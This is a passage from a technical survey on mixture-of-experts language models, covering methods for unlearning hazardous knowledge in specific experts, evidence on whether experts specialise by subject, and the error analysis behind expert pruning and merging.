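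Their remedy, the Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework (SEUF), changes a single expert in the whole model. It picks the expert with the highest average gate value on the forget text and freezes everything else except that expert's part of the router. An extra loss term keeps the expert selected:

anchor loss = ‖g − a‖²

where g lists the router's gate values and a has a 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. SEUF changes only 0.06% of the weights. With RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, it lowered the hazardous score to 25%, the level of guessing, and left MMLU at 54%, compared with 36% for RMU alone.

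One control experiment casts doubt on whether SEUF erases the knowledge. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, applying RMU to a randomly chosen expert lowered the hazardous score from 38% to 27%, slightly further than applying it to the selected expert (29%). A random expert is unlikely to have held the knowledge, so changing it probably disrupted the running vector enough to block the answers, which is what RMU is designed to do. On Qwen1.5-MoE, applying RMU to a random expert was much less effective and left the score at 35%.

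Zhu and colleagues tested directly whether the abandoned experts still held knowledge. After unlearning Qwen3-30B-A3B with RMU, they made the model use its original experts again on the hazardous questions whose routing had changed. Accuracy rose from 26% to 37%. The change in routing had therefore hidden some of the knowledge, though probably not all that was missing, since even the older and smaller Qwen1.5-MoE scores 42% before unlearning.

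Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation (GRIP) restricts how the router may change. If retain text originally used an expert, the router's weights for that expert may change only at right angles to the running vector, which leaves the expert's score unchanged. If the text did not use the expert, the expert's score may change, but not by enough to bring it into the top eight. GRIP enforces these conditions approximately, on one batch of text at a time, and the experts themselves can still change. A variant that takes less compute lets the router change, then recalculates its weights to restore the original scores on retain text.

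To measure drift, Zhu and colleagues divide the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning by the number selected at either time. Two sets of eight experts that have five in common thus score 5/11, or 0.45. They also separated the effect of the router constraint from the effect of changing more experts:

| Constraint on the router | Experts changed | Routing stability | General accuracy | Accuracy regained with original experts |
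|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.43 | 35% | 11 points |
| Penalty (SEUF) | One | 0.89 | 58% | 8 points |
| Penalty | All | 0.88 | 47% | 7 points |
| Strict | One | 0.96 | 60% | 7 points |
| Strict (GRIP) | All | 0.96 | 65% | 3 points |

Most of the gain in general accuracy came from keeping the routing stable. Under a strict constraint, restoring the old routes regained 7 points of accuracy when one expert had been changed and 3 when all had been, which suggests that several experts had held part of the knowledge. But these differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues go too far in calling the result genuine erasure, because their check restores the old routes without retraining the model. RMU also brings dense models' accuracy on the removed topic close to guessing, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge by retraining such models.

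Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give another argument against changing only one expert. In their experiments, the model relied heavily on several experts when processing the text it was meant to forget. A method limited to one of them has to change it drastically to suppress the topic, which harms the model's other abilities.

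They also found that the experts most active on forget text often see little retain text. An expert's gradient can be written as

−p_f × (average forget gradient) + λ × p_r × (average retain gradient)

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and λ is the weight of the retain loss. Suppose an expert processes 40% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens. The forget gradient then counts 20 times as much as the retain gradient if λ is 1. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert but would hold back experts that see plenty of retain text.

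Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts (TRACE) uses a standard rule for finding outliers to select the experts that the text to be forgotten uses unusually often, and changes only those. It also gives more weight to tokens from the text to be retained when they pass through the selected experts. On Qwen1.5-MoE, TRACE lowered the average hazardous-knowledge score from 54% to 27% and kept MMLU at 58%, close to the original 60%. SEUF reached a similar hazardous-knowledge score but left MMLU at 49%. Plain gradient difference left MMLU at 23%.

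Most of this improvement came from selecting the experts, which gave an MMLU score of 57% even without the reweighting. This seems to contradict Zhuang and colleagues, who found that MMLU was 26% after changing six experts in different layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 51% after changing only one. The results may differ because Zhuang and colleagues used gradient ascent in their comparison, whereas Xie and colleagues trained on retain text at the same time.

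The choice of retain text also matters. When Xie and colleagues used retain text about biology and computer security, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE did with general encyclopedia text. The specialised text passed through more of the same experts as the forget text and so protected them. The experts used for the hazardous topic were evidently also used for legitimate knowledge.

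### Weak methods or shared weights

These failures might all be due to poor methods, and a better method might remove a topic cleanly. This is largely true of the recovery of forgotten facts. If shared weights were the only obstacle, a method without a retain term could erase the facts by destroying those weights, along with everything else that depended on them. Deeb and Roger found that the facts often survived even without a retain term, because training had suppressed the answers, which was easier than erasing the facts.

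Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LACUNA* by planting facts in weights they chose. They divided invented people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Text about a group's personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, could change only that group's weights, while other text could change all the weights. Three groups then became the forget set and the other three the retain set.

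Leading unlearning methods suppressed the personal details well but were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple gradient method should change, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted attempts to recover them. So existing methods fail to isolate the right weights even when the facts to forget and the facts to retain are stored in separate places. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes changing the MLP layers that look up a fact instead of the parts that later extract the answer, since other parts of the model might still extract knowledge left in the running vector.

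The planted facts depended on many weights throughout the network, but the facts to forget and the facts to keep used different weights. The success of the informed method therefore confirms that knowledge can be widely spread and still removable. Theory suggests that the two kinds of fact usually share weights in an ordinary model, so knowing where the facts are stored may not be enough there.

Wybitul and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by applying the same unlearning methods to different models. They trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. During a share of the training steps, which ranged from none to all depending on the model, articles about biology could change only a small reserved part of each layer. The more steps they restricted in this way, the more the model's internal vectors for biology differed from those for other subjects. The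 team then applied three unlearning methods without giving them any information about the reserved part.

At the same increase in loss on biology text, RMU and a version of gradient difference raised the loss on unrelated text only about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. The methods and text were the same for all the models, so weak methods alone cannot explain this difference. With the third method, the loss differed by a factor of only 1.3, which is within the range of error. That method pushes the weights away from their old values while training on retain text and never uses the forget set, so it had less opportunity to benefit from the separation.

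The models were small, and the special training may have changed more than the amount of sharing. The experiment measured how much the model lost elsewhere but did not test whether biology would return after retraining. Within those limits, it is the best evidence that shared representations cause collateral damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for image generators. Its theorem predicts a trade-off between robust removal and keeping other concepts, and the severity depends on how entangled the concepts are.

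Better methods can reduce the damage by accounting for the sharing. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) finds the directions that are common across many texts and removes them from the activations and gradients before calculating the change to the weights, so the change follows directions specific to the forgotten fact. This should work well where those directions are distinct, but if they overlap with something worth keeping, even a perfectly aimed change would damage it. Repeating the planting experiment with the forget and retain facts in the same weights would show how large that damage is.

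## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model respond to

The experts that Xie and colleagues changed to suppress hazardous biology were also used for legitimate biology. Researchers can study how experts divide their work without altering a model, by feeding it text from known sources and recording which experts the routers choose. The first studies of this kind disagreed about whether the choice is related to the text's subject. Several papers from 2026 explain much of this disagreement, but they disagree about what a single expert does.

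### Early reports

Mistral AI's Mixtral, released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. Its developers were surprised to find no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). OpenMoE, a research model described in an early 2024 paper, seemed to route by token identity, sending a given word to much the same experts regardless of context. The developers of OLMoE, another open model from 2024, reported that text from different domains used markedly different experts.

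Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), a different team from the one behind *EMO*, suspect in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the first two results are special cases. Mixtral's experts probably began as copies of a dense model's MLP layers, and OpenMoE may have had too little training. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues compared the word "apple" in an everyday sentence with the same word in computer code. The first layer used mostly the same experts for both, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

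### Why routing need not follow subjects

A router assigns each token to experts separately, so in a sentence about kidney disease it routes "the" and "of" as well as "nephron". According to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B each have a small group of experts that receives words such as "the", "a" and "in" in every domain, along with question cues such as "Which" and "Suppose". The paper calls this group a standing committee and proposes that other experts supply specialised knowledge, but its evidence for these roles is a qualitative case study.

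The router multiplies the running vector by a table of weights R, so the scores of two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂ differ by R(h₁ − h₂). If the vectors are nearly equal, so are the scores, and the tokens go to nearly the same experts. Tokens with very different vectors can also get the same scores. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the running vector has 2,048 numbers and each router produces 128 scores, so the vector can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting any score. A router can therefore separate subjects only if their running vectors already differ in directions that affect the scores.

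Load balancing adds a pressure that ignores subjects altogether. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, write the common penalty as

penalty = E × Σ fᵢPᵢ

where E is the number of experts and the sum runs over all of them. Here fᵢ is the fraction of routing choices that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average share that softmax gave it. In words, we multiply how much work each expert received by how strongly the router favoured it, add up the results, and multiply by the number of experts. If four experts are equally busy, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼ and the penalty is 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If one expert gets everything, the penalty is 4. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the router's scores for busy experts relative to idle ones.

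The effect on specialisation depends on how much text goes into these averages. Across thousands of articles on different subjects, a chemistry expert and a law expert can each receive an equal share of the text, but within a single chemistry article, equal use means that every expert must process some of the chemistry. Falke and colleagues note that public training software often balances the tokens on each machine separately, and that one machine may hold only a single sequence.

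To measure this effect, they trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Thai and Arabic. Each model had one layer of 32 experts and used four per token, so every language could have four experts to itself. An expert's purity was the fraction of its tokens that came from its most common language, counting only tokens that clearly belonged to one language. When the penalty was applied to one sequence at a time, weakening it made the experts purer but left some with too few tokens. Applying it across up to 64 sequences together made the experts purer and distributed tokens among them more evenly. Models that did well on both measures also predicted text better. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less.

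When Falke and colleagues forced every token to its own language's experts, the model did worse than with learned routing, even though the languages were so distinct. It did best when they fixed the routing of only about half the tokens, those most typical of one language, and let the router place the rest, such as digits and punctuation.

They also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 lowered the loss, most of all on specialised text such as mathematics and research papers. Better specialisation among the experts would explain this, but they could not check, because their purity measure needs text with clearly separate domains.

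Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the effect. In their simplified model, each running vector is the sum of a part shared by all the tokens and a part of its own. A router that spreads the tokens evenly must give the shared part the same score for every expert, so the shared part doesn't affect which expert it chooses. If all the tokens come from chemistry articles, the shared part presumably includes whatever marks them as chemistry, which a router would need to find a chemistry expert. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, which had a balancing penalty, the router gave little weight to the direction that tokens had most in common. They saw no such suppression in Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers balanced the experts without a penalty.

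### Geometry or meaning

Wang and colleagues argue that experts reflect the geometry of the running vectors and not necessarily any subject a person would recognise. Their data show that geometry and subject often go together, so broad differences in subject still show up in routing. They compared 100 sequences of general web text with 100 sequences of mathematical text in five models. Sequences with similar running vectors used similar experts, and two sequences from the same source tended to have more similar vectors than a web sequence and a mathematical one.

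Finer differences are harder to find. Wang and colleagues recorded which experts three MoE models used to process solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing. They then measured the overlap between these groups as Zhu and colleagues did for routing drift, by dividing the number of experts in both groups by the number in either.

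Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same problem, and by about the same amount between one model's solutions to different problems. It overlapped considerably more between one model's repeated solutions to the same problem. Changing the writer thus altered the routing about as much as changing the problem did, which is good evidence against experts that each handle one type of problem. But all the texts were competition mathematics, so the 60% figure does not show whether mathematics and medicine use different experts.

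Routing can also change between processing a prompt and generating a response. In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon activated almost the same experts, but the model used different ones as it worked on its answer to the exam question. Wang and colleagues suspect that, during the prompt, the late layers were already preparing the opening words of the response, which hardly depend on the prompt in this model. They did not see a comparable effect in an ERNIE model that answers without a reasoning stage. Someone who surveyed gpt-oss-20b using only prompts would wrongly conclude that its late experts don't specialize.

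### One task or many

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well one can tell from a single neuron's activation whether a token has some property, such as being a verb or part of a LaTeX typesetting formula. They tested 58 properties in 12 models. In MoE models, the best single neuron in the experts was often almost perfect, while the best one in a dense model usually did much worse. The advantage grew as models ran a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, with 1 billion active parameters, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion. These results match the prediction by Elhage and colleagues that MoE models should need less superposition.

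The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. Herbst and colleagues report the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts in which to find a good neuron by chance, whereas a dense model has only one MLP per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excluded many tokens that the neuron might have misclassified.

Herbst and colleagues next asked a language model to describe whole experts in selected layers of three MoE models. For each expert, they gave the language model the 20 passages in which the expert's output, multiplied by its gate value, was largest. Most of the labels describe narrow operations. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. The researchers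 conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than broad subject specialists or simple processors of particular tokens.

To check the labels, they had the language model use each one to pick out the expert's passages from a mixture in which half belonged to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that rises as more of the right passages are found and falls as more wrong ones are included. These scores are less impressive than they look, since accepting every passage would score 0.67.

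They also wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the labeled expert was among the eight that most promoted the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it idle 80% of the time. This control adds little evidence, because OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so an average expert is idle for 87.5% of tokens anyway.

Their numerical argument against broad specialists is weaker. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as a sign that experts have narrow tasks. But merging clusters hides differences, so using more clusters tends to increase the measured difference even for an expert with a broad subject.

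Lasy and colleagues think such labels capture only an expert's most conspicuous activity. They made labels by the same method and tested them on a set of passages, only 15% of which belonged to the expert, with stricter rules for what counted as a match. The average F1 was 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Labels based on many separate features of the text scored 0.60 and 0.49.

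Their explanation is that an expert handles many small, unrelated subjects. To test it, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router chooses an expert. They sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning, then counted how many groups the expert's 20 features fell into. The features of an expert with a single speciality should all fall into one group, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6. Experts averaged 10.8 groups in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

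Each of these experts therefore responds to a varied mix of subjects, though the mix is more coherent than a random collection. Expecting each expert to match only one group is a strict standard, because a true mathematics expert could easily cover several of the 50 groups. But some combinations fit no sensible subject, such as the expert that responded both to a type of instruction in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. Lasy and colleagues reason that such subjects can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. For the same reason, features that never occurred together shared directions more readily in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

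Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found much clearer specialities in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the outputs of three layers. Since a layer's output is a sum over experts, they could calculate exactly how much each expert contributed to a feature. In layer 30, the largest of the eight gate values averaged 0.23, but the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the experts' positive contributions to it. They defined a main contributor as an expert responsible for at least a fifth of a feature's activation on average. About 62% of the features had exactly one main contributor, and another 23% had two.

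A language model then judged what the features were about. The table compares four experts in layer 30 with a random sample of features from the other 127.

| Theme | This expert's features on the theme | Other experts' features on the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Web page programming | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

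Not every expert was this coherent. One responded to algorithms as well as to exercise and health. Of the layer's 128 experts, 28 responded mainly to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, while 36 responded to features that belong to no subject, such as punctuation, languages and names.

The two autoencoder studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhuo and colleagues looked at the features an expert mainly produces, while Lasy and colleagues looked at the features that lead the router to choose it. An expert could produce most of the features for Java and still process much other text while contributing little to it. The models they studied also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so its experts can each be more specialized.

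Even a coherent expert doesn't necessarily store its facts separately. An average expert in layer 30 was a main contributor to about 9,200 features but has only 768 neurons, which is about 12 features per neuron. The true ratio may be lower, because Zhuo and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can split one feature into several. Still, the Java expert may well resemble the imaginary group of medical experts described earlier, which handled one subject but spread each fact across all their weights.

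### Which neurons matter for a subject

An expert can serve several subjects with different neurons, and routing records would not reveal it. Zhou and colleagues (not to be confused with Zhuo and colleagues) therefore scored individual neurons. If a neuron has activation a at a token and its expert has gate value p, the neuron's importance for a sample of text is

importance = √(Σ (p × a)²) × length of the output vector

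where the sum runs over all the tokens in the sample and p is zero whenever the expert does not run. If an expert runs for two tokens with gate values of 0.5 and 0.2, and one of its neurons has activations of 6 and 20, the products are 3 and 4. The square root of 9 + 16 is 5, and an output vector of length 0.4 gives an importance of 2. A neuron can thus score highly because it responds strongly or because the router often chooses its expert.

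Zhou and colleagues applied the score to six MoE models and nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only ordinary text. They split the documents in each group in half and picked the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that were most important for each half. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is 6,144 of the 98,304 neurons in each layer. Two random selections of this size would share about 6% of their neurons.

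| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between halves of the same group | 66% | 58–74% |
| Overlap between different groups | 16% | 15–24% |
| Top neurons selected for only one group | 38% | 28–40% |
| Experts enriched for a group | 16% | 13–23% |
| Group's exclusive neurons that are in its enriched experts | 83% | 66–83% |
| Group's own routing that goes to these experts | 40% | 27–40% |
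| Other groups' routing that goes to these experts | 14% | 11–23% |

An expert is enriched for a group if the group's share of that expert's exclusive neurons exceeds its share of all exclusive neurons in the layer by more than chance would explain. For example, if mathematics accounts for 10% of the exclusive neurons in a layer but 30% of those in one expert, that expert is enriched threefold for mathematics. It may still contain many neurons for code or medicine.

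Several controls show that routing alone does not explain the pattern. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between the two halves of a group is 66%, but it would be 38% if they used the same experts and a random set of neurons within them. Different groups also use different neurons inside the same expert. The overlap between groups is 16%, but it would be 29% if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every group.

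Vocabulary explains part of the sharing of neurons. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that occurred in every half of every group. The overlap between groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so common tokens use many of the same neurons in every group. But the gap between same-group and cross-group overlap was still 74–91% of its original size. The same tokens activated different neurons in different contexts, just as Wang and colleagues found that the word "apple" activated different experts in different contexts.

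The format of the text also mattered. Averaged over several selection sizes, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons, while two samples with the same subject and format shared more than 60%. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions to find the neurons for medicine would therefore miss many that the model uses for other medical text.

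The importance ranking of experts can also stay nearly the same while the ranking of the neurons inside them changes. Between successive saved versions of OLMoE during its main training, the expert rankings had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for the neuron rankings. The neuron changes accumulated, and the rankings in the first and last versions had a correlation of only 0.34. The later training that turns a model into an assistant changed the rankings much less.

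These results reconcile much of the dispute. Domains do prefer certain experts, as OLMoE's developers reported, because the important neurons cluster there. The experts nevertheless serve several domains, which is why Mixtral's developers could look at routing and see no clear division by topic. But the nine groups are too broad to show whether an expert performs one narrow operation or many unrelated ones. An "exclusive" neuron might close brackets in code, and with more groups it might no longer be exclusive. (On the other hand, a neuron that serves medicine in both formats does not count as exclusive, although it may serve no other subject.)

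The link between neurons and routing also partly reflects how often each expert runs. Across experts, the median correlation between enrichment and routing preference ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the model. When Zhou and colleagues divided out the number of tokens each expert had processed, the median correlation fell to between 0.16 and 0.38.

The last two rows of the table show that the enriched experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B receive 40% of the routing for their own group, with the other 60% going to other experts. They also receive 14% of the routing for other text, close to the 16% they would receive if the router chose at random. Deleting them to remove a subject would therefore leave much of that subject's processing in place and disrupt the processing of other text.

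### What routing records cannot show

A neuron or expert that is active on mathematical text may not be necessary for mathematics. Zhou and colleagues tested this for neurons by zeroing the 10% with the highest importance scores for one group. Without the neurons for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. Without either set for mathematics, they scored less than 8% on two mathematics tests. Removing a random 10% of the neurons never lowered a score by more than 16 percentage points. The models therefore need the neurons with high importance scores, and Zhou and colleagues also use these scores to choose which neurons to keep when pruning. But they tested each damaged model only on the subject they had targeted. Most of a group's top neurons also rank highly for some other group, so scores on other subjects probably fell too.

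In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) found that statistics about whole experts predicted far less. They tested four common measures of an expert's importance, including how often the router chooses it and its average gate value when it runs. At a given token, they switched off the running expert that ranked highest on a measure and recorded how much harder the next token became to predict. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked running expert. If the measure were informative, switching off the highest-ranked expert would generally hurt prediction more.

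They tried each measure in five layers of three models, using 200 tokens for each test. None of the 60 combinations showed a reliable difference. The gate value for the particular token did predict the damage in the last layer of OLMoE, but not in any other layer they tested. With 200 tokens they could have missed small effects, and switching off one expert for one token is a much milder change than deleting it from the model. Still, the result is a reason not to infer an expert's importance from routing records. The router may regularly choose an expert for chemistry even though the other experts it chooses would have led to the same prediction without it.

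## What happens inside a layer when an expert is removed

Engmann and colleagues switched off one expert for one token at a time, whereas expert pruning permanently deletes many experts, usually a quarter or half of those in each layer. After pruning, the router still uses the same weights to score the remaining experts. The damage comes from what the layer computes in place of the missing output, and from how that change affects later layers.

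### The substitute and the rescaling

If expert j is deleted from a layer that runs the eight highest-scoring experts for each token, the layer's output does not change for tokens that did not use j. For a token that did use j, the router selects the ninth-ranked expert, i, instead. Softmax then recalculates the gate values so that they again add up to 1.

Let g be the gate values before the deletion, g′ the values after it, and f the experts' outputs. The seven surviving experts had a total gate value of 1 − gⱼ and now have 1 − g′ᵢ. Their proportions to one another stay the same, so each gate value changes by the factor (1 − g′ᵢ) / (1 − gⱼ). Subtracting the new output ĥ from the old output h gives

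h − ĥ = [gⱼfⱼ − g′ᵢfᵢ] − (gⱼ − g′ᵢ)/(1 − gⱼ) × Σ gₖfₖ

where the sum runs over the seven survivors. Lasby and colleagues call the part in square brackets the substitution error and the rest the renormalisation error. (They write the denominator as 1 − gⱼ + g′ᵢ, which makes little difference when eight experts share the total.) The renormalisation error only makes the survivors' combined output somewhat longer. The substitution error is usually larger, because it swaps one expert's output for another's, which may point in a quite different direction.

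The substitution error has an upper limit. If R is the sum of e^score over the survivors, then gⱼ = y/(R + y) with y = e^(score of j), and g′ᵢ is the same fraction with the score of i. This fraction grows with y, and expert i had the lower score, so g′ᵢ cannot exceed gⱼ. The difference between two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together. Writing ‖f‖ for the length of f, we get

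‖gⱼfⱼ − g′ᵢfᵢ‖ ≤ gⱼ(‖fⱼ‖ + ‖fᵢ‖)

The error reaches this limit only when the two outputs point in opposite directions and have equal gate values. If the substitute produced the same output with the same gate value, the error would be zero.

The first worked example followed one token through a layer that runs two of its four experts. If we delete expert 4, expert 3 runs in its place, and we'll assume its output is (−1.0, 1.0). The values of e^score were 12 for expert 2 and 3 for expert 3, so the new gate values are 12/15 = 0.8 and 3/15 = 0.2.

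| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 0.6 × (1.0, −2.0) = (0.6, −1.2) | 0.8 × (1.0, −2.0) = (0.8, −1.6) |
| Expert 4 | 0.4 × (3.0, 0.5) = (1.2, 0.2) | deleted |
| Expert 3 | idle | 0.2 × (−1.0, 1.0) = (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Layer output | (1.8, −1.0) | (0.6, −1.4) |

The substitution error is (1.2, 0.2) − (−0.2, 0.2) = (1.4, 0), and the renormalisation error is (0.6, −1.2) − (0.8, −1.6) = (−0.2, 0.4). They sum to (1.2, 0.4), which has a length of 1.26, compared with 2.06 for the original output. The substitution error has a length of 1.4, below its limit of 0.4 × (3.04 + 1.41) = 1.78.

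A better choice of gate values would not help much. *Shared Low-rank Basis Factorization for Data-free Mixture-of-Experts Compression* (2026) derives the gate value that would let a surviving expert make up for a deleted one as well as possible:

g*ᵢ = gᵢ + gⱼ (fⱼ · fᵢ) / ‖fᵢ‖²

If expert 2 alone had to replace expert 4, its ideal gate value would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 2/5 = 0.76. An error of length 1.16 would remain because expert 2 can supply only the part of the missing output that lies along its own direction. The formula for this ideal value contains fⱼ, the output of the deleted expert, so the router could calculate it only if that expert were still there.

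### How many tokens lose an expert

Suppose someone deletes a random quarter of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaving 96, and suppose that the router uses all experts equally. The chance that all eight of a token's experts survive in one layer is

(96/128) × (95/127) × … × (89/121) ≈ 0.093

or about 9%. If the model's 48 layers are independent, the chance of keeping every expert in all of them is 0.093⁴⁸, or about 3 in 10⁵⁰. On average, a token loses two of its eight experts in each layer and 96 of its 384 in the whole model. Deleting just one expert per layer would leave the original experts in place throughout for only 4.5% of tokens.

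A good pruning method deletes experts that few tokens use, which improves these odds. If the deleted quarter of the experts had received only 5% of the routing, about 66% of tokens would keep all eight of their experts in a given layer, but only about three in a billion would keep them through all 48 layers. Almost every token therefore passes through some substitute experts, and the quality of the pruned model depends on how large the resulting errors are.

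### How errors reach later routers

The layer's output goes into the running vector, which the next router uses to score its own experts. Ignoring attention, the next layer in the worked example should have received (2.3, 1.0) but now receives (1.1, 0.6). Suppose its router scores expert A with the weights (1, 0) and expert B with (0, 2). A would have scored higher, 2.3 to 2.0, but after the deletion B does, 1.2 to 1.1. If only one of them can run, the next layer uses the wrong expert even though none of its own experts were deleted.

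Hyeon and Do (2026), in *Is Retraining-Free Enough?*, point out that even when all the originally chosen experts survive and run, the gate values stay the same only if every earlier layer produced its original output. They compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B by pruning experts, by merging them, and by replacing each with a compact approximation, and ran it on 100 questions that people had asked online. With all three methods, the overlap between the eight experts chosen before and after compression shrank in deeper layers. Replacing experts with approximations deletes none of them, so in that case the routing changed only because the running vector had changed.

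They then tested how much of the damage retraining the routers could undo. They kept 80 of Qwen's 128 experts, froze them, and trained only the routers, which hold about 0.04% of the model's weights, to match the original model's next-token probabilities. After about two hours of training, scores improved on most benchmarks. Retraining helped Mixtral much less. With five of its eight experts left and two running per token, Mixtral's router can choose from only ten pairs, while the pruned Qwen model's router can still choose from 29 billion sets of eight. Retraining also did nothing for models whose scores had fallen almost to zero.

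Hyeon and Do conclude that a mismatch between router and experts is a major cause of the damage. The experiment only partly supports this, because retraining the router may not only correct bad choices but also find new combinations of experts that make up for the missing ones. Recovering the rest of the performance must require the deleted weights or changes to the other parts that stayed frozen.

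Pruning can also delete neurons inside every expert instead of deleting whole experts, which leaves the routing structure intact. *TENP* (2026) found that deleting neurons evenly from all the experts caused a larger error in the early layers than deleting whole experts did, because it also removed neurons from the few experts that mattered most. But the error then grew more slowly from layer to layer, and was smaller in the middle and deep layers.

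### Choosing which experts to delete

An obvious method is to run the model on sample text (calibration data), count how many tokens each expert serves, and delete the least used ones. This treats all uses as equal, although one expert may contribute far more to the output than another. Lasby and colleagues instead start from the limit on the substitution error. They cannot know ‖fᵢ‖ in advance, because the substitute differs from token to token, but they can measure gⱼ‖fⱼ‖. A small gⱼ also limits how much a bad substitute can contribute. Their method, Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP), gives each expert the score

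Sⱼ = average of gⱼ‖fⱼ‖ over the tokens for which expert j runs

and deletes the experts with the lowest scores. An invented example shows how it differs from other measures. Expert A serves 1,000 tokens with a gate value of 0.05 and an output of length 2. Expert B serves only 20, with a gate value of 0.3 and an output of length 10.

| Measure | Expert A | Expert B | Expert to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
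| Tokens served | 1,000 | 20 | B |
| Sum of output lengths (EAN) | 2,000 | 200 | B |
| Sum of gate value × output length (EASY-EP) | 100 | 60 | B |
| Mean output length (MAN) | 2 | 10 | A |
| Mean gate value × output length (REAP) | 0.1 | 3 | A |

Expert B is a specialist, so removing it would take away a large part of the layer's output for the tokens routed to it. Averaging over only an expert's own tokens protects specialists like B from pruning. When Lasby and colleagues deleted half the experts in two very large models, pruning experts by how often they were used nearly destroyed the models' ability to program, while REAP largely preserved it.

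The derivation does not require this choice of average. Minimizing the total error over all the text would mean also counting how many tokens each deletion affects, which would make A, with its sum of 100, the more important expert. REAP in effect treats a few large errors as worse than many small ones, which is plausible because a small error is less likely to change which token the model predicts. The score also does not account for the direction of an expert's output. Two experts with nearly the same output may both have high scores, even though deleting one does little harm if the other takes its place.

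### Why merging loses information

Expert merging seems to avoid the problem of deletion by replacing several experts with an average of their weights. In the usual method, the merged expert receives the sum of the gate values that the originals would have had. Lasby and colleagues show that this causes an error of its own. When experts i and j run for a token, they contribute

gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ) × [r fᵢ + (1 − r) fⱼ], where r = gᵢ/(gᵢ + gⱼ)

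The expression in square brackets is the expert that would replace the pair perfectly, but its recipe r changes from token to token. A merged expert has a fixed recipe, α fᵢ + (1 − α) fⱼ. For each token, the squared error is therefore

(gᵢ + gⱼ)² × (r − α)² × ‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²

If the other two factors are unrelated to r, we can minimize the average error by choosing α to minimize the average of (r − α)² over all tokens. That average equals the variance of r plus (mean of r − α)², so setting α to the mean of r removes the second term but leaves the variance. The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion, or if the experts produce identical outputs.

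For example, suppose the two experts' outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their gate values add up to 0.5. If r is 0.9 for one token and 0.1 for another, the correct contributions are (0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45). The best merged expert has α = 0.5 and contributes (0.25, 0.25) for both tokens, because the router can no longer mix the two outputs differently for each token.

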